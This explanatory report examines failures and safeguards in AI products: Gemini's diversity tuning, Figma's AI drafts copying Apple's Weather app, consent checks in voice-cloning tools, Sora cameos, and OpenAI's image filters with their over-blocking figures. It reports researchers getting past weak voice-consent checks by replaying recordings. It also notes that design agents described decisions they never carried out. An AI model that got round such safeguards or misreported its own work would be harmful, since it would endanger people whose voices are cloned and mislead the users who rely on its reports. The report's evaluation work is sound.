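| Unspecified person | "Someone walking a dog" | A range of people across many pictures | Any group gets less than half of its target share |
| Specified group | "A white veterinarian with a dog" | The requested group every time | More than 1% of pictures show someone else, or the feature refuses one group more often than another |
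| Historical scene | "German soldiers in 1943" | People who could plausibly have been there | More than 1% of pictures show someone a historian would rule out |

For the first row, the team has to write down its target shares before testing. For the second, it should run the same prompt with each group's name to catch cases where "a Black family" works and "a white family" doesn't. The third row should include scenes in which several groups took part, such as Union soldiers in the American Civil War, because otherwise a model could pass by making everyone in the past white.

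The team must also keep the three results separate. Suppose it tests one version with no adjustment and another that adds variety to every prompt, and counts how often each gives a correct result:

| Version | Unspecified person | Specified group | Historical scene | Average of the three | Average if 80% of prompts are unspecified |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| No adjustment | 10% | 98% | 90% | 66% | 27% |
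| Variety added to every prompt | 90% | 60% | 50% | 67% | 83% |

The two versions have almost the same simple average. If most of the test prompts leave the person unspecified, as they might in a test designed to find bias, the adjustment appears very successful even though it gets half of the historical scenes wrong. A score that only counts how many groups appear would be worse, because every historically inaccurate soldier would raise it.

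Friedrich and colleagues found this problem in real results. Their benchmark has 60 subjects: 20 that leave the person open, 20 that imply a gender and 20 that imply a race. Precision is the share of the groups shown that belong in the picture, and recall is the share of the groups that belong that the model shows. The combined score is

F1 = 2 × precision × recall / (precision + recall).

Suppose there are four racial groups. A model that draws samurai from all four has a precision of 1/4 and a recall of 1, while a model that draws farmers from only one has a precision of 1 and a recall of 1/4. Both have an F1 of 0.4, so F1 doesn't distinguish between the two faults. Among the models Friedrich and colleagues tested without extra adjustments, Firefly had the best F1 even though it was the most likely to add unsuitable people.

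Someone also has to check the benchmark's list of subjects with a set race. It includes "olympic medal winner", which is hard to defend. A team that copied the list would penalize a model for drawing medalists of different races.

### What changed when the pictures returned

Google began letting Gemini make pictures of people again in late August 2024, six months after the pause. In its announcement, *New in Gemini*, the company said it had switched to Imagen 3, improved its test sets, run red-teaming exercises and adopted clear product principles. Gemini would not make photorealistic pictures of identifiable people or any pictures of minors.

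The release was also more gradual. Paying subscribers and business customers got the feature first, in English, as an early-access version. Free users followed in early 2025, according to 9to5Google. This limited how many people would see a new fault, whereas the first launch had reached most of the world at once.

*Imagen 3* gives more detail about the tests. A team outside model development compared the pictures for 140 professions. It separately looked for pictures that didn't match prompts that named a group or implied one through history or culture, which are two of the three kinds of prompt in the table. Google reports that the model behaved as users would expect, but doesn't give the number of prompts or an error rate.

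The figures for professions improved only moderately. The share of people with the three lightest skin tones fell from 71% to 59%, and the share who looked like women rose from 30% to 36%. These results describe the model, but the 2024 fault came from tuning the feature. Google says it runs further safety evaluations within each application, but the report doesn't include results from Gemini itself.

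### Who appears in current models' pictures

Recent measurements suggest that the original problem is still there. *Neutral Prompts, Non-Neutral People* (Balestri, 2026) tested the late-January versions of Google's Gemini 2.5 Flash Image and OpenAI's GPT Image 1.5 through their developer interfaces. The study ran each of four prompts, such as "a person, photorealistic", 400 times on each model and used software to classify the faces.

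| | Gemini 2.5 Flash Image | GPT Image 1.5 | Both together |
|---|---|---|---|
| Women | 93.7% | 29.4% | 61.5% |
| White people | 95.9% | 96.9% | 96.4% |
| Black people | 0% | 2.4% | 1.2% |
| Average apparent age | 26.5 | 31.7 | Not reported |

The overall figure for women shows only a mild imbalance because it combines two models with strong, opposite imbalances. A company that switched from one model to the other would change most of the people of unspecified gender in its customers' pictures from women to men, or the reverse. Results also depended on the prompt's wording. GPT Image 1.5 drew men for 99.2% of the prompts for "a human being" but only 27.5% of those for "someone", so a team that tested a single phrase could reach the wrong conclusion.

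Google withdrew a feature because it added variety where it didn't belong. Two years later, a Google model made 1,600 pictures of an unspecified person, and the software classified none of the people in them as Black. The comparison isn't exact, because the Gemini app may add instructions that the developer interface doesn't. The racial labels are also crude. Balestri found a wider range of skin tones in the Google model's pictures than in OpenAI's, and suspected that makeup explained part of the difference.

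Newer models also don't reliably solve the problem. In *Newer Is Not Fairer*, Gupta and Brown (2026) made 8,000 pictures of 20 occupations with four generations of Stable Diffusion. From the oldest generation to the newest, the share of men was 77.0%, 77.3%, 81.0% and 70.1%. Women make up 48% of American scientists but 1 to 18% of the scientists in the pictures, depending on the model. Overall, 59.1% of the people looked white, and that share rose slightly over the generations. The newest of these models dates from 2024, so the study is better evidence of the trend than of how today's best products perform.

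Suppliers' documents may not help a feature team choose a model. Google DeepMind promises "historically accurate scenes" in its model card *Gemini 3.1 Flash Image* (2026) but gives no figures on who appears in the pictures. A team that adds this model to a product would have to run all three kinds of prompt itself, with its own hidden instructions in place.

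## Figma's Make Designs and the unchecked component files

Google's problem came from tuning it had added to a model. In the same year, Figma, whose software many teams use to design apps and websites, had trouble with the files of ready-made parts it gave a model to work with.

### From launch to withdrawal

Figma released Make Designs in beta on June 26, 2024, at its annual conference, Config, according to Forrester's *Software Design Gets An AI Infusion From Figma*. Users described an app, and the feature drafted a screen for them to edit.

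About a week later Andy Allen, cofounder of Not Boring Software and a speaker at Config, asked Make Designs for a "weather app". He tried three times, and each result was very close to Apple's Weather. Gruber, who writes the technology blog Daring Fireball, noticed that the drafts even had Apple's bars for each day's temperature range, which he found hard to read in the original.

Figma's chief executive, Dylan Field, replied on Twitter that his staff had found the problem within hours and would disable the feature until they had checked the underlying files. 404 Media's *Figma Disables AI App Design Tool After It Copied Apple's Weather App* quotes him: "Ultimately it is my fault for not insisting on a better QA process". He also blamed himself for pushing the team hard to meet the conference deadline.

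### How the copies got in

Later in July Noah Levin, a vice president of design, published a fuller explanation on Figma's blog. As AppleInsider describes it, Make Designs used several off-the-shelf models, including OpenAI's GPT-4o and Amazon's Titan, and Figma hadn't trained or changed any of them. What Figma supplied was the material they worked from:

1. Figma commissioned two design systems, one for mobile apps and one for desktop. A design system is a library of reusable parts, such as buttons, cards and lists. These two had hundreds of components, plus examples of how to put them together.
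2. When a user typed a prompt, the software sent it to the model along with data describing the components and examples.
3. The model looked at the examples, picked some of the components and arranged them into a screen.

A model working this way can return a copy of Apple's app even if the app wasn't in its training data, as long as one of the parts is already a copy. Levin wrote, in a post 9to5Mac quotes at length, that Figma reviewed both design systems during development and a private beta. In the week before Config, the company added new components and example screens "that we simply didn't vet carefully enough". A few resembled parts of real apps and appeared in the designs produced by certain prompts. The private beta couldn't have exposed them, because its testers were using an earlier set of files.

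The temperature bars fit this explanation. A model that assembles supplied parts is unlikely to produce such an unusual chart unless one of the parts contains it. Drafts made with and without the late files would have been much stronger evidence, but Figma didn't publish any. Fast Company Middle East pointed out that nobody knew whether the outside models had been trained on Apple's apps. 9to5Mac added that Figma hadn't said where the new components came from, and wondered why the feature was still off if a few late files were the whole problem.

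### Who carries the risk

A customer who asks for a weather app hasn't asked for a copy of Apple's, so the copying was an unprompted harm. In *Figma AI just copies Apple's Weather app every time*, Lovejoy quotes a post by Allen warning designers to check existing apps or change the drafts heavily, because they might otherwise get into legal trouble without knowing it. A freelancer could sell a draft to a client as original work and then have to explain the resemblance.

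Copying from Apple's app is also easy to spot because so many people know it. If the screen had come from a small company's booking app, the customer would probably never have noticed, and the company would have lost whatever was distinctive about its design.

Figma acknowledges in its annual report to investors, *Form 10-K* (2025), that its AI features could produce work that infringes other people's rights. It adds that some AI suppliers promise to cover such claims but that the cover may be inadequate. A supplier would have even less reason to pay for a copy that came from Figma's own files.

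Gruber blamed Figma, not the technology: "'AI' didn't do this. Figma did this." He assumed that Figma had trained the model on existing apps, which Field denied. The denial strengthens Gruber's main point, because Figma commissioned the components, added the last of them and chose the release date. Pixel Envy's *Figma Disables A.I. Design Tool After It Copied Apple's Weather App* argued for judging this copying by the same moral standard as AI copies of artists' and reporters' work, where people stand to lose more than Apple did. A later update to the article blamed the commissioned components instead of the AI layer.

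### Taking the pressure off the deadline

Field's admission explains why the check was weak. To protect the next release, someone other than the person pushing for the date needs the power to hold a feature back. It also helps to make delays less disruptive. Figma could have launched with the files that had already been through a private beta and added the new components in a later update. It could also have demonstrated the feature on stage and opened it to customers a few weeks later.

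An asset freeze makes this routine. The team picks a date, say two weeks before release, after which nobody changes the components, the examples or the hidden instructions. Software can enforce the freeze by computing a hash of the files, a short code that changes if any file does. The team stores the hash with its test results, and the release system rejects any version with a different hash. The team can still make an urgent correction, but must then restart the tests.

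The team also needs a record of who drew each component, when, under what license, and which existing apps the designer was looking at. Contractors should hand over their reference images along with the finished work. The record gives reviewers something to compare each component with, and if one turns out to be a copy, the team can quickly find everything else by the same person. It can't prove originality, because a designer may reproduce something from memory.

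### How many tests it would have taken

Finding this fault would have taken very few tests, if someone had run them after the last change. If the feature copied Apple's app in a share *q* of weather requests, the chance of three copies in three tries is *q*³, which is 5% when *q* is about 0.37, so the true share was probably at least 37%. At that rate, seven tries have a 96% chance of producing at least one copy. The estimate is rough, because it treats the tries as independent and a designer who got an ordinary draft would have had no reason to post about it. Even so, this fault was far more common than the harms that take thousands of tests to find.

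A team could list 100 common kinds of app and generate ten drafts of each. It should rerun the whole set after the freeze. For smaller changes during development, it can log the components each draft uses and rerun only the prompts likely to use new ones.

It should also check the components and example screens directly, before any model uses them. That would be the quickest way to find a copied chart. This check isn't enough on its own, because a model can arrange harmless parts into a screen that looks like someone else's.

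### Comparing drafts with known apps

No reviewer remembers every popular app, so software has to find the closest matches. The technology existed before Figma launched Make Designs. *A Multi-modal Neural Embeddings Approach for Detecting Mobile Counterfeit Apps* (2020) used icons and descriptions to look for imitations on Google's app store. *Computational Approaches for App-to-App Retrieval and Design Consistency Check* (2023) used CLIP to measure how similar two apps are based on their screenshots, and its methods run on a personal laptop.

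Rusia, Bhole and colleagues (2026), in *Design Creativity Bench*, developed a more careful measure for web pages. They work for Kombai, which sells AI design tools. Their software cuts each page into segments, such as a navigation bar or a table, and matches the segments of one page with those of the other. They trained it on pairs of images to ignore changes of wording, icons, color and spacing, and to react when someone deletes, reorders or regroups parts. The overall score runs from 0 to 1:

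*S* = 0.9 × layout similarity + 0.1 × color similarity.

Layout similarity is a weighted average over the matched segments, with more weight on large segments near the top of the page. Segments without a match count as zero.

To check the measure, three people looked at two pairs of designs at a time and chose the pair that was more alike. A random guess would match their choice about half the time.

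| Method | Agreement with the reviewers |
|---|---|
| A general image model from Google, whole page | 61.3% |
| A version of CLIP trained on screenshots, whole page | 73.8% |
| The segment method | 82.5% |
| Grok 4.6, a general AI model, as judge | 88.5% |
| One reviewer compared with another | 85.0% |

Comparing whole screenshots with a general image model is therefore a poor check. Grok's judgments matched people's most often, but it had a different weakness. When Rusia and colleagues edited designs step by step, Grok's similarity score failed to track the changes in three of 18 sequences. In all three, the design was moving closer to the one it was being compared with, which is the direction that matters for copying. The segment method tracked the changes in all 18.

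A draft can copy one part of another design and still have a low overall similarity score. Suppose a draft weather screen has a ten-day forecast that makes up 40% of the layout and scores 0.95 for similarity to Apple's, while the rest of the layout scores 0 and the colors score 0.5. The layout score is 0.4 × 0.95 = 0.38, and the overall score is 0.9 × 0.38 + 0.1 × 0.5 = 0.39. Two AI models from different companies averaged 0.41 on the same brief, so the draft's score would not stand out. A team checking for copies should record the score of the closest segment as well as the overall score.

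### Where a common layout ends and copying begins

Every weather app shows a place, a temperature and a forecast, and users benefit when these appear where they expect them. A rule against any resemblance would therefore make the drafts worse. It is more useful to distinguish choices that the app's purpose explains, such as a list of days, from choices that someone could easily have made differently, such as using the same unusual chart, the same order of panels and the same icons in the same places as another app.

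Rusia and colleagues listed 51 workable structures for a single screen on which an administrator gives staff access rights. They estimated that two designers working separately would pick the same one about 3% of the time. A language model supplied the weights for this estimate, so it is an illustration and doesn't describe real designers. The estimate still supports treating a close match in many details as suspicious.

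AI tools weaken that inference, because their designs resemble each other without copying any particular product. In *Design Theater*, Imteyaz, Imteyaz and colleagues (2026) gave 24 tasks to five design tools and found that the results differed little in overall look and layout and more in color, though they compared the tools only with each other. They also cite earlier research which found that websites grew more alike after 2007, largely because developers adopted the same frameworks. In *Design Creativity Bench*, two AI designs for the same brief had an average similarity of 0.41, compared with 0.24 for a human design and an AI design. The human designers had been adapting published work from online galleries, so starting from someone else's design is normal practice and doesn't have to produce a copy.

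A team can set its limit by measuring how alike existing apps are. If it collects 20 weather apps, it should find each app's closest match among the other 19 and set the limit from those 20 scores. Before setting the limit, it should check the closest pairs in case some of the apps copied each other. If the team instead used a score that only 5% of all pairs exceed, the limit would be too low, because each draft is compared with all 20 apps. Assuming the comparisons are independent, a draft no closer to these apps than they are to each other would exceed that limit at least once 64% of the time (1 − 0.95²⁰).

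Drafts over the limit should go to a designer who knows the category. The team can't tell from the score whether a draft infringes anyone's rights, so a lawyer may need to look at the worst cases. The team can be strict before release, since a false alarm only means redrawing a component.

### First Draft and the products that followed

Figma brought the feature back in September 2024 as First Draft. AlternativeTo's *Figma relaunches AI-powered 'First Draft' app generator after initial backlash over fraud* describes a limited beta that let users choose among four libraries, the simplest of which produced wireframes (plain outlines of a screen). A wireframe leaves out most of what makes an app's appearance distinctive, so this option reduces the risk.

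Users could now inspect the components too. *Figma's First Draft AI Feature is NOT what you think*, a review by DesignerUp, which sells design courses, traced the feature's drafts to a library of 372 components that anyone could open. The review repeats Figma's claim that it had tested the new version extensively, but gives no test results. When the reviewer asked for a video app for Marvel films, one picture showed a character much like Superman, who belongs to Marvel's rival DC. That picture probably came from Amazon's image model, and vetting the components would not have prevented it.

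Levin had hoped to connect the feature to each customer's own design system, and Figma's later products do this. Figma Make, which turns prompts into working prototypes, entered beta in May 2025, CMSWire reported. In April 2026 Figma let customers load their own components and styles into it, according to The Human2AI's *Figma* (2026). Figma then released an agent that draws and edits designs on request. It entered beta in May, according to Design Compass' *Figma Unveils AI Agent Inside Canvas* (2026), and became generally available on October 6. A customer that uses only its own components is less likely to receive a stranger's design from Figma. But the customer then has to check those components itself, and its library may include a kit that somebody downloaded years ago.

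McSaveney (2026) notes in *Figma's AI agent is live, what NZ website buyers should ask* that customers can also attach written rules for the agent to consult before it draws. A company could add a rule against imitating other apps, but it would have to test whether the agent follows it. The company also should not rely on the agent's description of a draft as original. In the five tools that Imteyaz and colleagues tested, none of them Figma's, about a quarter of the design decisions the tools described did not fully appear in the finished interface.

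The agent may also be harder to repair than Make Designs was. Figma says it has fine-tuned the underlying models for design work, according to The Next Web's *Figma builds its own AI assistant that can design alongside you*. In 2024 Figma could delete the faulty files, but if a fine-tuned model has memorized someone's screen design, Figma would have to retrain the model or filter its output. Figma therefore needs records of where both its training examples and its components came from.

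No published test shows whether Figma's tools copy less than they did in 2024. *Does AI Save Time on Product Design?* (2026), a randomized experiment with Figma Make, measured time saved, design quality and ease of use. Rusia and colleagues tested models outside Figma's products and didn't compare the results with well-known apps. If Figma kept the 2024 files, it could ask designers to compare drafts from the original feature, First Draft and the agent without telling them which tool made each one. Adobe could do the same with versions of Firefly.

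## Voice-cloning products and proof of consent

In voice cloning, the customer supplies the risky material, whereas Figma supplied the files that caused its trouble. The software takes a short recording of someone speaking and makes a synthetic voice that can read any text. A podcaster can correct a misread date without re-recording the episode, and a teacher can narrate a course from a script. An impostor can also phone a grandmother in her grandson's voice and ask for bail money. The audio alone may not show which of these is happening, because the main difference is whether the speaker agreed. Some products therefore ask for proof of consent before they make the clone.

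### Six products tested on a colleague's voice

Consumer Reports, an American nonprofit that tests consumer products, compared these checks in March 2025 in *Do These 6 AI Voice Cloning Companies Do Enough to Prevent Misuse?* Brookman (2025), its director of technology policy, described the test to a US Senate subcommittee in *The Good, the Bad, and the Ugly*. The researchers chose six free or cheap products with a range of safeguards. They tried to clone an employee's voice with each product, using publicly available audio, and easily succeeded with four. The prices below come from NBC Miami.

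| Product | Proof of consent | Price of a clone |
|---|---|---|
| ElevenLabs | A ticked box or similar declaration | $5 |
| Speechify | A ticked box or similar declaration | Free |
| PlayHT | A ticked box or similar declaration | Free |
| Lovo | A ticked box or similar declaration | Free |
| Resemble AI | A set phrase, recorded live | $1 |
| Descript | A recorded statement of consent | Free |

Brookman counts four products with no technical check. NBC Miami counts five with safeguards that are easy to get around, because it includes Resemble AI, whose check the researchers also got past because it failed to distinguish a live speaker from a recording. The researchers had real difficulty only with Descript's check. But Descript, like Speechify, PlayHT and Lovo, required only a name and an email address to open an account, so anyone who got past its check would be hard to trace.

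Gradient Flow's *The Rise of Voice Cloning* notes that the sample was small and that the study relied partly on the companies' own answers. Consumer Reports also picked the six to show a range of practices, so "four out of six" isn't an estimate for the whole industry. Still, one success is enough to show that a product has no technical check.

### What the companies replied and what changed

Claburn reported in The Register that Consumer Reports had sent the companies questions in November 2024 and that several defended their practices. Resemble AI told NBC News that it had "robust safeguards". ElevenLabs listed customer screening, a voice CAPTCHA, a block on the voices of hundreds of public figures, and signed metadata in its audio, according to Biometric Update's *‘Hi mom, it’s me’*. None of these measures stopped the researchers from cloning their colleague's voice. The CAPTCHA may cover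 only some clones, since ElevenLabs sells both a quick "instant" clone and a "professional" one, and Fora Soft (2026), a software vendor, writes that the two require different consent.

Speechify didn't answer Consumer Reports' questions, according to a later complaint against it. Both Speechify and PlayHT had suggested prank calls as a use for their voices. It is hard to see how a company can advertise pranks and also expect customers to get permission from the person they imitate.

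PlayHT has since closed. *Meta Acquires AI Startup That Generates Human-Sounding Voices* (Shibu, 2025) reported that Meta had bought the company behind it. *Top 7 PlayHT alternatives in 2026*, a page by its competitor ElevenLabs, dates the shutdown to December 31, 2025. Users lost their voice clones and had no direct way to move them. A podcaster can make another clone, but someone who can no longer speak may have lost a voice they used every day. A company should at least return users' original recordings before closing such a product.

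Speechify has made the clearest change. In July 2026 the Consumer Federation of America asked federal and state regulators to investigate the company. Its *Draft Complaint* (2026) alleges that Speechify Studio, the company's product for creators, showed users a script to read but accepted speech that didn't match it. In August Speechify announced a stricter check for its developer interface, which other companies use to build on its voices. Since September 23, cloning a voice through that interface has required a recording of the speaker reading a phrase that Speechify has just issued. Speechify's *Migrating to verified voice-cloning consent* explains that developers got less than the usual 12 months' notice because cloning without a check on consent is "a safety liability".

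The change came 18 months after the Consumer Reports study and a few weeks after the complaint, though the timing doesn't prove that either caused it. It applies to the developer interface, which isn't the product named in the complaint. Voices cloned before the change still work, including any that customers made without the speaker's knowledge. Speechify could ask account holders to verify those voices over several months and offer another method for people who can no longer speak.

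### What each check proves

A ticked consent box proves only that the account holder claimed to have permission, so it won't stop someone who is willing to commit fraud. It takes an honest user a second to tick, and it may remind someone to ask before cloning a colleague's voice. It also gives the company something to cite in a legal dispute.

A consent statement read aloud is stronger proof if the software checks that the words match the required text and that the voice matches the sample. With only the first check, anyone could read the statement, and with only the second, any recording of the speaker would pass. Completing both checks takes an honest user a minute or two in a quiet room. But if the statement never changes, one recording of it can be reused, including for purposes the speaker never agreed to.

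Voice-cloning products can guard against reused recordings by asking the speaker to read a new random phrase. Hugging Face's *Voice Cloning with Consent* (2025) describes a design in which a language model writes a new text of about 20 words for each session. The speaker reads it into a microphone, with no option to upload a file, and the cloning model starts only if the words match. Speechify's phrases work once and expire quickly. A match is good evidence that the recording was made for this request, but another speech generator could have produced it, as Hugging Face acknowledges.

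The wording of the phrase also matters, because an impostor could trick someone into reading a mere remark about the weather. Hugging Face's phrases include a sentence such as "I give my consent to use my voice for generating audio", followed by the model's name, so the speaker knows what the recording is for.

*OriginStory Abstract*, a project summary published by the US Federal Trade Commission, proposes a way to check that a person is really speaking. Sensors already found in many devices would measure throat vibrations and mouth movements along with the sound. A recording played from a loudspeaker lacks these signals. The signals don't identify the speaker, so a product would still have to compare the voice with the sample.

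Any of these checks becomes easier to beat as the number of allowed attempts rises. If an impostor has a 5% chance of passing each time and the product allows ten independent tries, the chance of passing at least once is 1 − 0.95¹⁰, or about 40%. With three tries, it is about 14%. A team should limit attempts per voice as well as per account, because opening another account may take only another email address.

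An identity document links the account to a legal name, which helps investigators and may deter people who would misuse the product only if they were anonymous. It doesn't show that the speaker agreed, since a person can present their own genuine passport and upload a neighbor's voice. People can also pass the check with forged or borrowed documents. The Consumer Federation of America argues that document checks are widely available and affordable, but honest users have to trust the company with a copy of the document, and some people have no suitable document. Consumer Reports recommends a lighter measure, collecting payment card details so that fraudulent audio can be traced to a customer.

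Software can enforce a list of barred voices without checking for consent. It compares each sample with stored recordings of protected people and refuses a match. ConductAtlas (2026), which archives companies' policies, recorded a clause on blocked celebrity voices in ElevenLabs' safety policy in September 2026. Such a list could stop someone from cloning a president's voice, but it won't include private individuals, such as a grandson whose voice is imitated in a call asking for bail money.

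A company also couldn't simply add everyone to the list of protected voices. Suppose the software wrongly matches two different people once in 100,000 comparisons. About 0.5% of honest customers would match someone on a list of 500 voices, rising to about 39% with a list of 50,000. The errors wouldn't be fully independent in practice, but a long list would still block many people for sounding like someone else.

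### People who can't read a phrase aloud

The stricter a spoken consent check is, the more completely it excludes people who have lost their voice. They are among those who could benefit most from cloning, and many have years of home videos that would provide a good sample. But they can't read a new sentence aloud, and a relative can't do it for them. Speechify's *Voice cloning consent* states that "permission relayed by someone else does not pass".

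People whose speech is impaired but not gone may fail too, because the software has trouble recognizing their words or their voice no longer resembles the old recordings. If 2% of honest applicants have impaired speech and the check rejects 40% of them but only 2% of everyone else, the overall rejection rate is still under 3%. The team therefore has to test the check separately on this group before release, including people with different conditions.

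Someone with a progressive illness can record consent while they can still speak. Hugging Face suggests saving the consent recording for later use, and also describes a version in which the speaker consents to a clone made from other, existing recordings. Combining the two would let a person give permission now and have the clone made later from better audio. If someone has already lost their speech, a staff member could video-call them, let them answer with whatever device they normally use, and confirm that the voice in the recordings is theirs. This takes longer, costs the company money, and might let an impostor fool the reviewer, but it is still far better than refusing people with no chance to appeal.

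When an estate licenses a dead person's voice, nobody can take part in a live check. The estate can only provide proof of the death, proof of who controls the rights, and a contract that says what the voice may be used for. These documents can be false, and heirs can disagree, so the request should go to a person with legal knowledge instead of through the self-service product. Consumer Reports recommends measures that suit this case well, including supervised cloning, access to the voice only for those who need it, and a contract that settles who is liable for misuse.

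All these checks happen when the clone is made, so they don't control what the voice says later. Consumer Reports also wants products to block phrases common in scams, and the Consumer Federation of America alleges that Speechify read several scam scripts aloud. Such a filter will have trouble with a script in which a frightened grandson asks for bail, because a radio dramatist may need the same lines.

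### Permission to use a face in Sora

OpenAI's video app Sora, launched on September 30, 2025, gave people more control after they had consented. A user who wanted to appear in videos recorded a short clip of their face and voice, which the app called a cameo. They then chose who could use it: only themselves, people they approved, mutual followers, or everyone. They could see and delete videos that other people made with it, and they could withdraw permission. Within days OpenAI also let users limit how their cameo was used, such as by keeping it out of political videos.

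A voice product could copy much of this. The speaker would get their own account, with a list of what the clone had said and a button to switch the clone off. The speaker could then read customers' unpublished scripts, so some customers would want the contract to restrict that access.

At launch, Sora blocked videos of living public figures who hadn't recorded a cameo, but allowed those of historical figures. Users soon made demeaning videos of Martin Luther King Jr., and Robin Williams's daughter asked people to stop sending her videos of her father. In mid-October, OpenAI and King's estate announced a pause on depictions of King. OpenAI also said representatives of recently deceased public figures could ask it to exclude those figures.

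So living people had to opt in before they could be depicted, but the dead could be depicted unless somebody objected. Grieving relatives therefore have to find out about each new app and write to each company. The gap was also easy to foresee. A team that lists the kinds of people who could appear (users with a cameo, other living people, the recently dead, the long dead) and asks who can give permission for each will notice that nobody has given permission for the dead. It could then block depictions of them until an estate agrees, with exceptions for uses such as history teaching.

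In March 2026 OpenAI announced that it was shutting down the Sora app. The permissions are a sensible design, but their effect is unknown without figures on how often people used a cameo against its owner's wishes.

### Does a check reduce fraud or move it?

An impostor who fails one product's check can try another product. Suppose 1,000 impostors use a product, a new check stops 90% of them, and 80% of those succeed elsewhere. The company sees misuse fall by 900 cases. The number of people cloning voices without permission falls by only 180:

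1,000 × 0.9 × (1 − 0.8) = 180.

Voice-cloning products with weak safeguards can undermine those with stronger ones. OPB's *It’s quick and easy to clone famous politicians’ voices, despite safeguards* (2024) describes a 2024 test of politicians' voices in which researchers defeated the spoken statements required by Descript, Invideo AI and Veed by using clones from tools that had no such requirement. Consent checks therefore protect people better as more companies adopt them, though openly available cloning software limits this benefit because people can run it without any company's check. Grace Gedye, who wrote the Consumer Reports study, told Claburn that such software complicates matters but that pushing American companies to do better is still worthwhile.

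She is probably right, because some impostors are less determined than others. The political consultant behind the 2024 robocalls imitating Joe Biden's voice used ElevenLabs, and police in Maryland accused a high school athletic director of faking a recording of his principal. People like these may well give up or reconsider if the convenient product blocks them. Brookman also describes criminal groups abroad that swap faces and voices during live calls. A check on a $5 product is unlikely to hinder these groups for long.

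Nobody has measured how many impostors give up when they meet a consent check. Americans reported losing $2.7 billion to impostor scams in 2023 and $3.5 billion in 2025, but those totals include every kind of impersonation, so they could rise even if consent checks were working, or fall for reasons unrelated to cloning. NBC Miami noted in 2025 that there was little research on how often audio scams use AI.

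Researchers could use Speechify's change to study whether misuse stops or moves to other companies. Speechify watermarks the audio it generates and now has a public tool that detects the watermark. Researchers could collect recordings of reported scam calls from before and after September 23, 2026, and run them through the detectors of several companies. If Speechify's share fell and its competitors' shares rose by about as much, most of the misuse would have moved. If the total number of cloned calls fell, some of the misuse would probably have stopped. The researchers would first have to check that the watermarks can still be detected after a phone call. Any effect would probably be slow, because the old clones still work.

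## OpenAI's image models as a component in other companies' products

A software company that uses an OpenAI image model in its product is also subject to OpenAI's filters, its rules about what people may make, and its schedule for replacing models. OpenAI opened gpt-image-1, the first of its GPT Image models, to outside developers in April 2025. OpenAI's *Introducing our latest image generation model in the API* (2025) lists Adobe's Firefly and Express and the video tool invideo as products that used the model, and Canva, GoDaddy and HubSpot as companies still exploring or experimenting with it. Magnific now sells access to a later model through its own developer interface, according to Magnific's *OpenAI GPT Image 2*, so a product built on that service has two companies, its maker and Magnific, between its users and OpenAI.

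OpenAI's image models produce so many images that even a small error rate matters. The company's *Introducing Images 2.6* (2026) puts the total at 4 billion images a week across ChatGPT, the coding tool Codex and the developer interface. If one in every 100,000 were harmful, that would be 40,000 harmful images a week.

### The safeguards that come with the model

OpenAI's *Addendum to GPT-4o System Card* (2025) describes the safeguards around the model behind gpt-image-1. The chat model can decline to start making an image. If it goes ahead, input filters check the text and any uploaded pictures. Output filters, including a model trained to reason about OpenAI's policies, then check the result.

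By September 2026 OpenAI had added a check for malicious edits that considers the uploaded picture and the prompt together. This is sensible because the editors tested in *Text-Aware, Vision-Blind* reacted mostly to the prompt and largely ignored the picture.

A company that uses OpenAI's image models in its product may not get every safeguard. According to OpenAI, a developer can send a prompt straight to the image model or to a general model such as GPT-6 Astra, which then calls the image model. The 2025 card lists refusals by the chat model as a safeguard for developers too, but a direct request may not pass through a chat model, so the feature team should test the route it will use.

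The rules for children are stricter. At the 2025 launch, OpenAI didn't allow edits to realistic photos of children, and it compared all uploads with known child sexual abuse material. It reports confirmed matches to the American clearinghouse for such material and bans the account. It also limits some content for users it believes are under 18. For other companies' products, OpenAI recommends identifying each user by a hashed name or email address, which doesn't show the user's age, so the company offering the product has to decide how to protect its younger users.

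A company that builds OpenAI's image models into its product has to check that OpenAI's metadata and invisible watermark, which mark an image as AI-made, remain intact after its own software processes the image. For example, a photo-editing app could weaken the watermark by pasting the customer's original pixels back over part of a generated image.

The buyer also takes on OpenAI's policy choices. OpenAI had tried to stop its DALL-E models from depicting any public figure, but it allowed adult public figures in the 2025 model unless they opted out. A design company that moved from DALL-E 3 to gpt-image-1 could have let its customers make fake pictures of politicians without otherwise changing its product.

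### Two scores on three test sets

In the 2025 card, OpenAI reports one score for avoiding output that breaks its policies and another for not refusing requests that its policies allow. A perfect score on each is 1. OpenAI tested the filters alone and then with the chat model's refusals added.

| Test set | Safeguards | Avoiding unsafe output | Not refusing acceptable requests |
|---|---|---|---|
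| Conversations written by outside red-teamers | Filters only | 0.955 | 0.941 |
| | Filters and refusals | 0.971 | 0.856 |
| Conversations written by software | Filters only | 0.969 | 0.899 |
| | Filters and refusals | 0.975 | 0.830 |
| Text prompts reflecting real-world scenarios | Filters only | 0.929 | 0.996 |
| | Filters and refusals | 0.932 | 0.993 |

Neither score means much without the other. A system that refuses everything gets 1 for avoiding unsafe output but 0 for accepting legitimate requests, while a system with no safeguards gets 1 for accepting legitimate requests. On the red-teamers' conversations, adding the chat model's refusals cut the unsafe rate from 4.5% to 2.9%, but over-blocking rose from 5.9% to 14.4%.

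The extra layer of refusals increases over-blocking more for some subjects than for others. For violent, abusive or hateful images, the refusals cut the unsafe rate on the red-teamers' set from 8.6% to 4.8% but raised over-blocking from 8.3% to 20.5%. For erotic images, the unsafe rate fell from 2.9% to 2.1% and over-blocking rose from 8.8% to 11.6%. The extra refusals would affect a company whose customers draw horror comics much more than one that sells greeting cards.

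With every safeguard on, 6.8% of the results for real-world scenarios were still unsafe, but this rate is harder to interpret because the set probably contains far more sensitive prompts than ordinary use does. OpenAI describes the set as representative of actual use, but its examples come from OpenAI's safety categories. ChatGPT users made more than 700 million images in the first week after launch, and if the rate applied to all of them, about 48 million would have broken OpenAI's rules. The set also contains only text prompts, so it provides no evidence about editing photos.

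### How a threshold trades one error for the other

An output filter typically gives each image a score and blocks those above a threshold. Lowering the threshold stops more harmful images and more harmless ones. The figures below are invented, and assume that 0.1% of the images are harmful:

| Block images that score above | Harmful images stopped | Harmless images blocked | Extra harmless images blocked for each extra harmful one stopped |
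|---|---|---|---|
| 0.9 | 80% | 0.5% | |
| 0.7 | 90% | 2% | 150 |
| 0.5 | 96% | 8% | 1,000 |
| 0.3 | 99% | 25% | 5,700 |

The last column compares each row with the one above it. If prevalence is *p*, and a change in the threshold raises the catch rate by Δ*s* and the false-positive rate by Δ*f*, the cost of each extra catch is

((1 − *p*) / *p*) × (Δ*f* / Δ*s*).

Each further step blocks more harmless images, because the harmful images that remain look more like harmless ones. A team could reasonably accept the last step for sexual images of real people and stop at the first for mild gore, but only if it has a separate threshold for each kind of harm.

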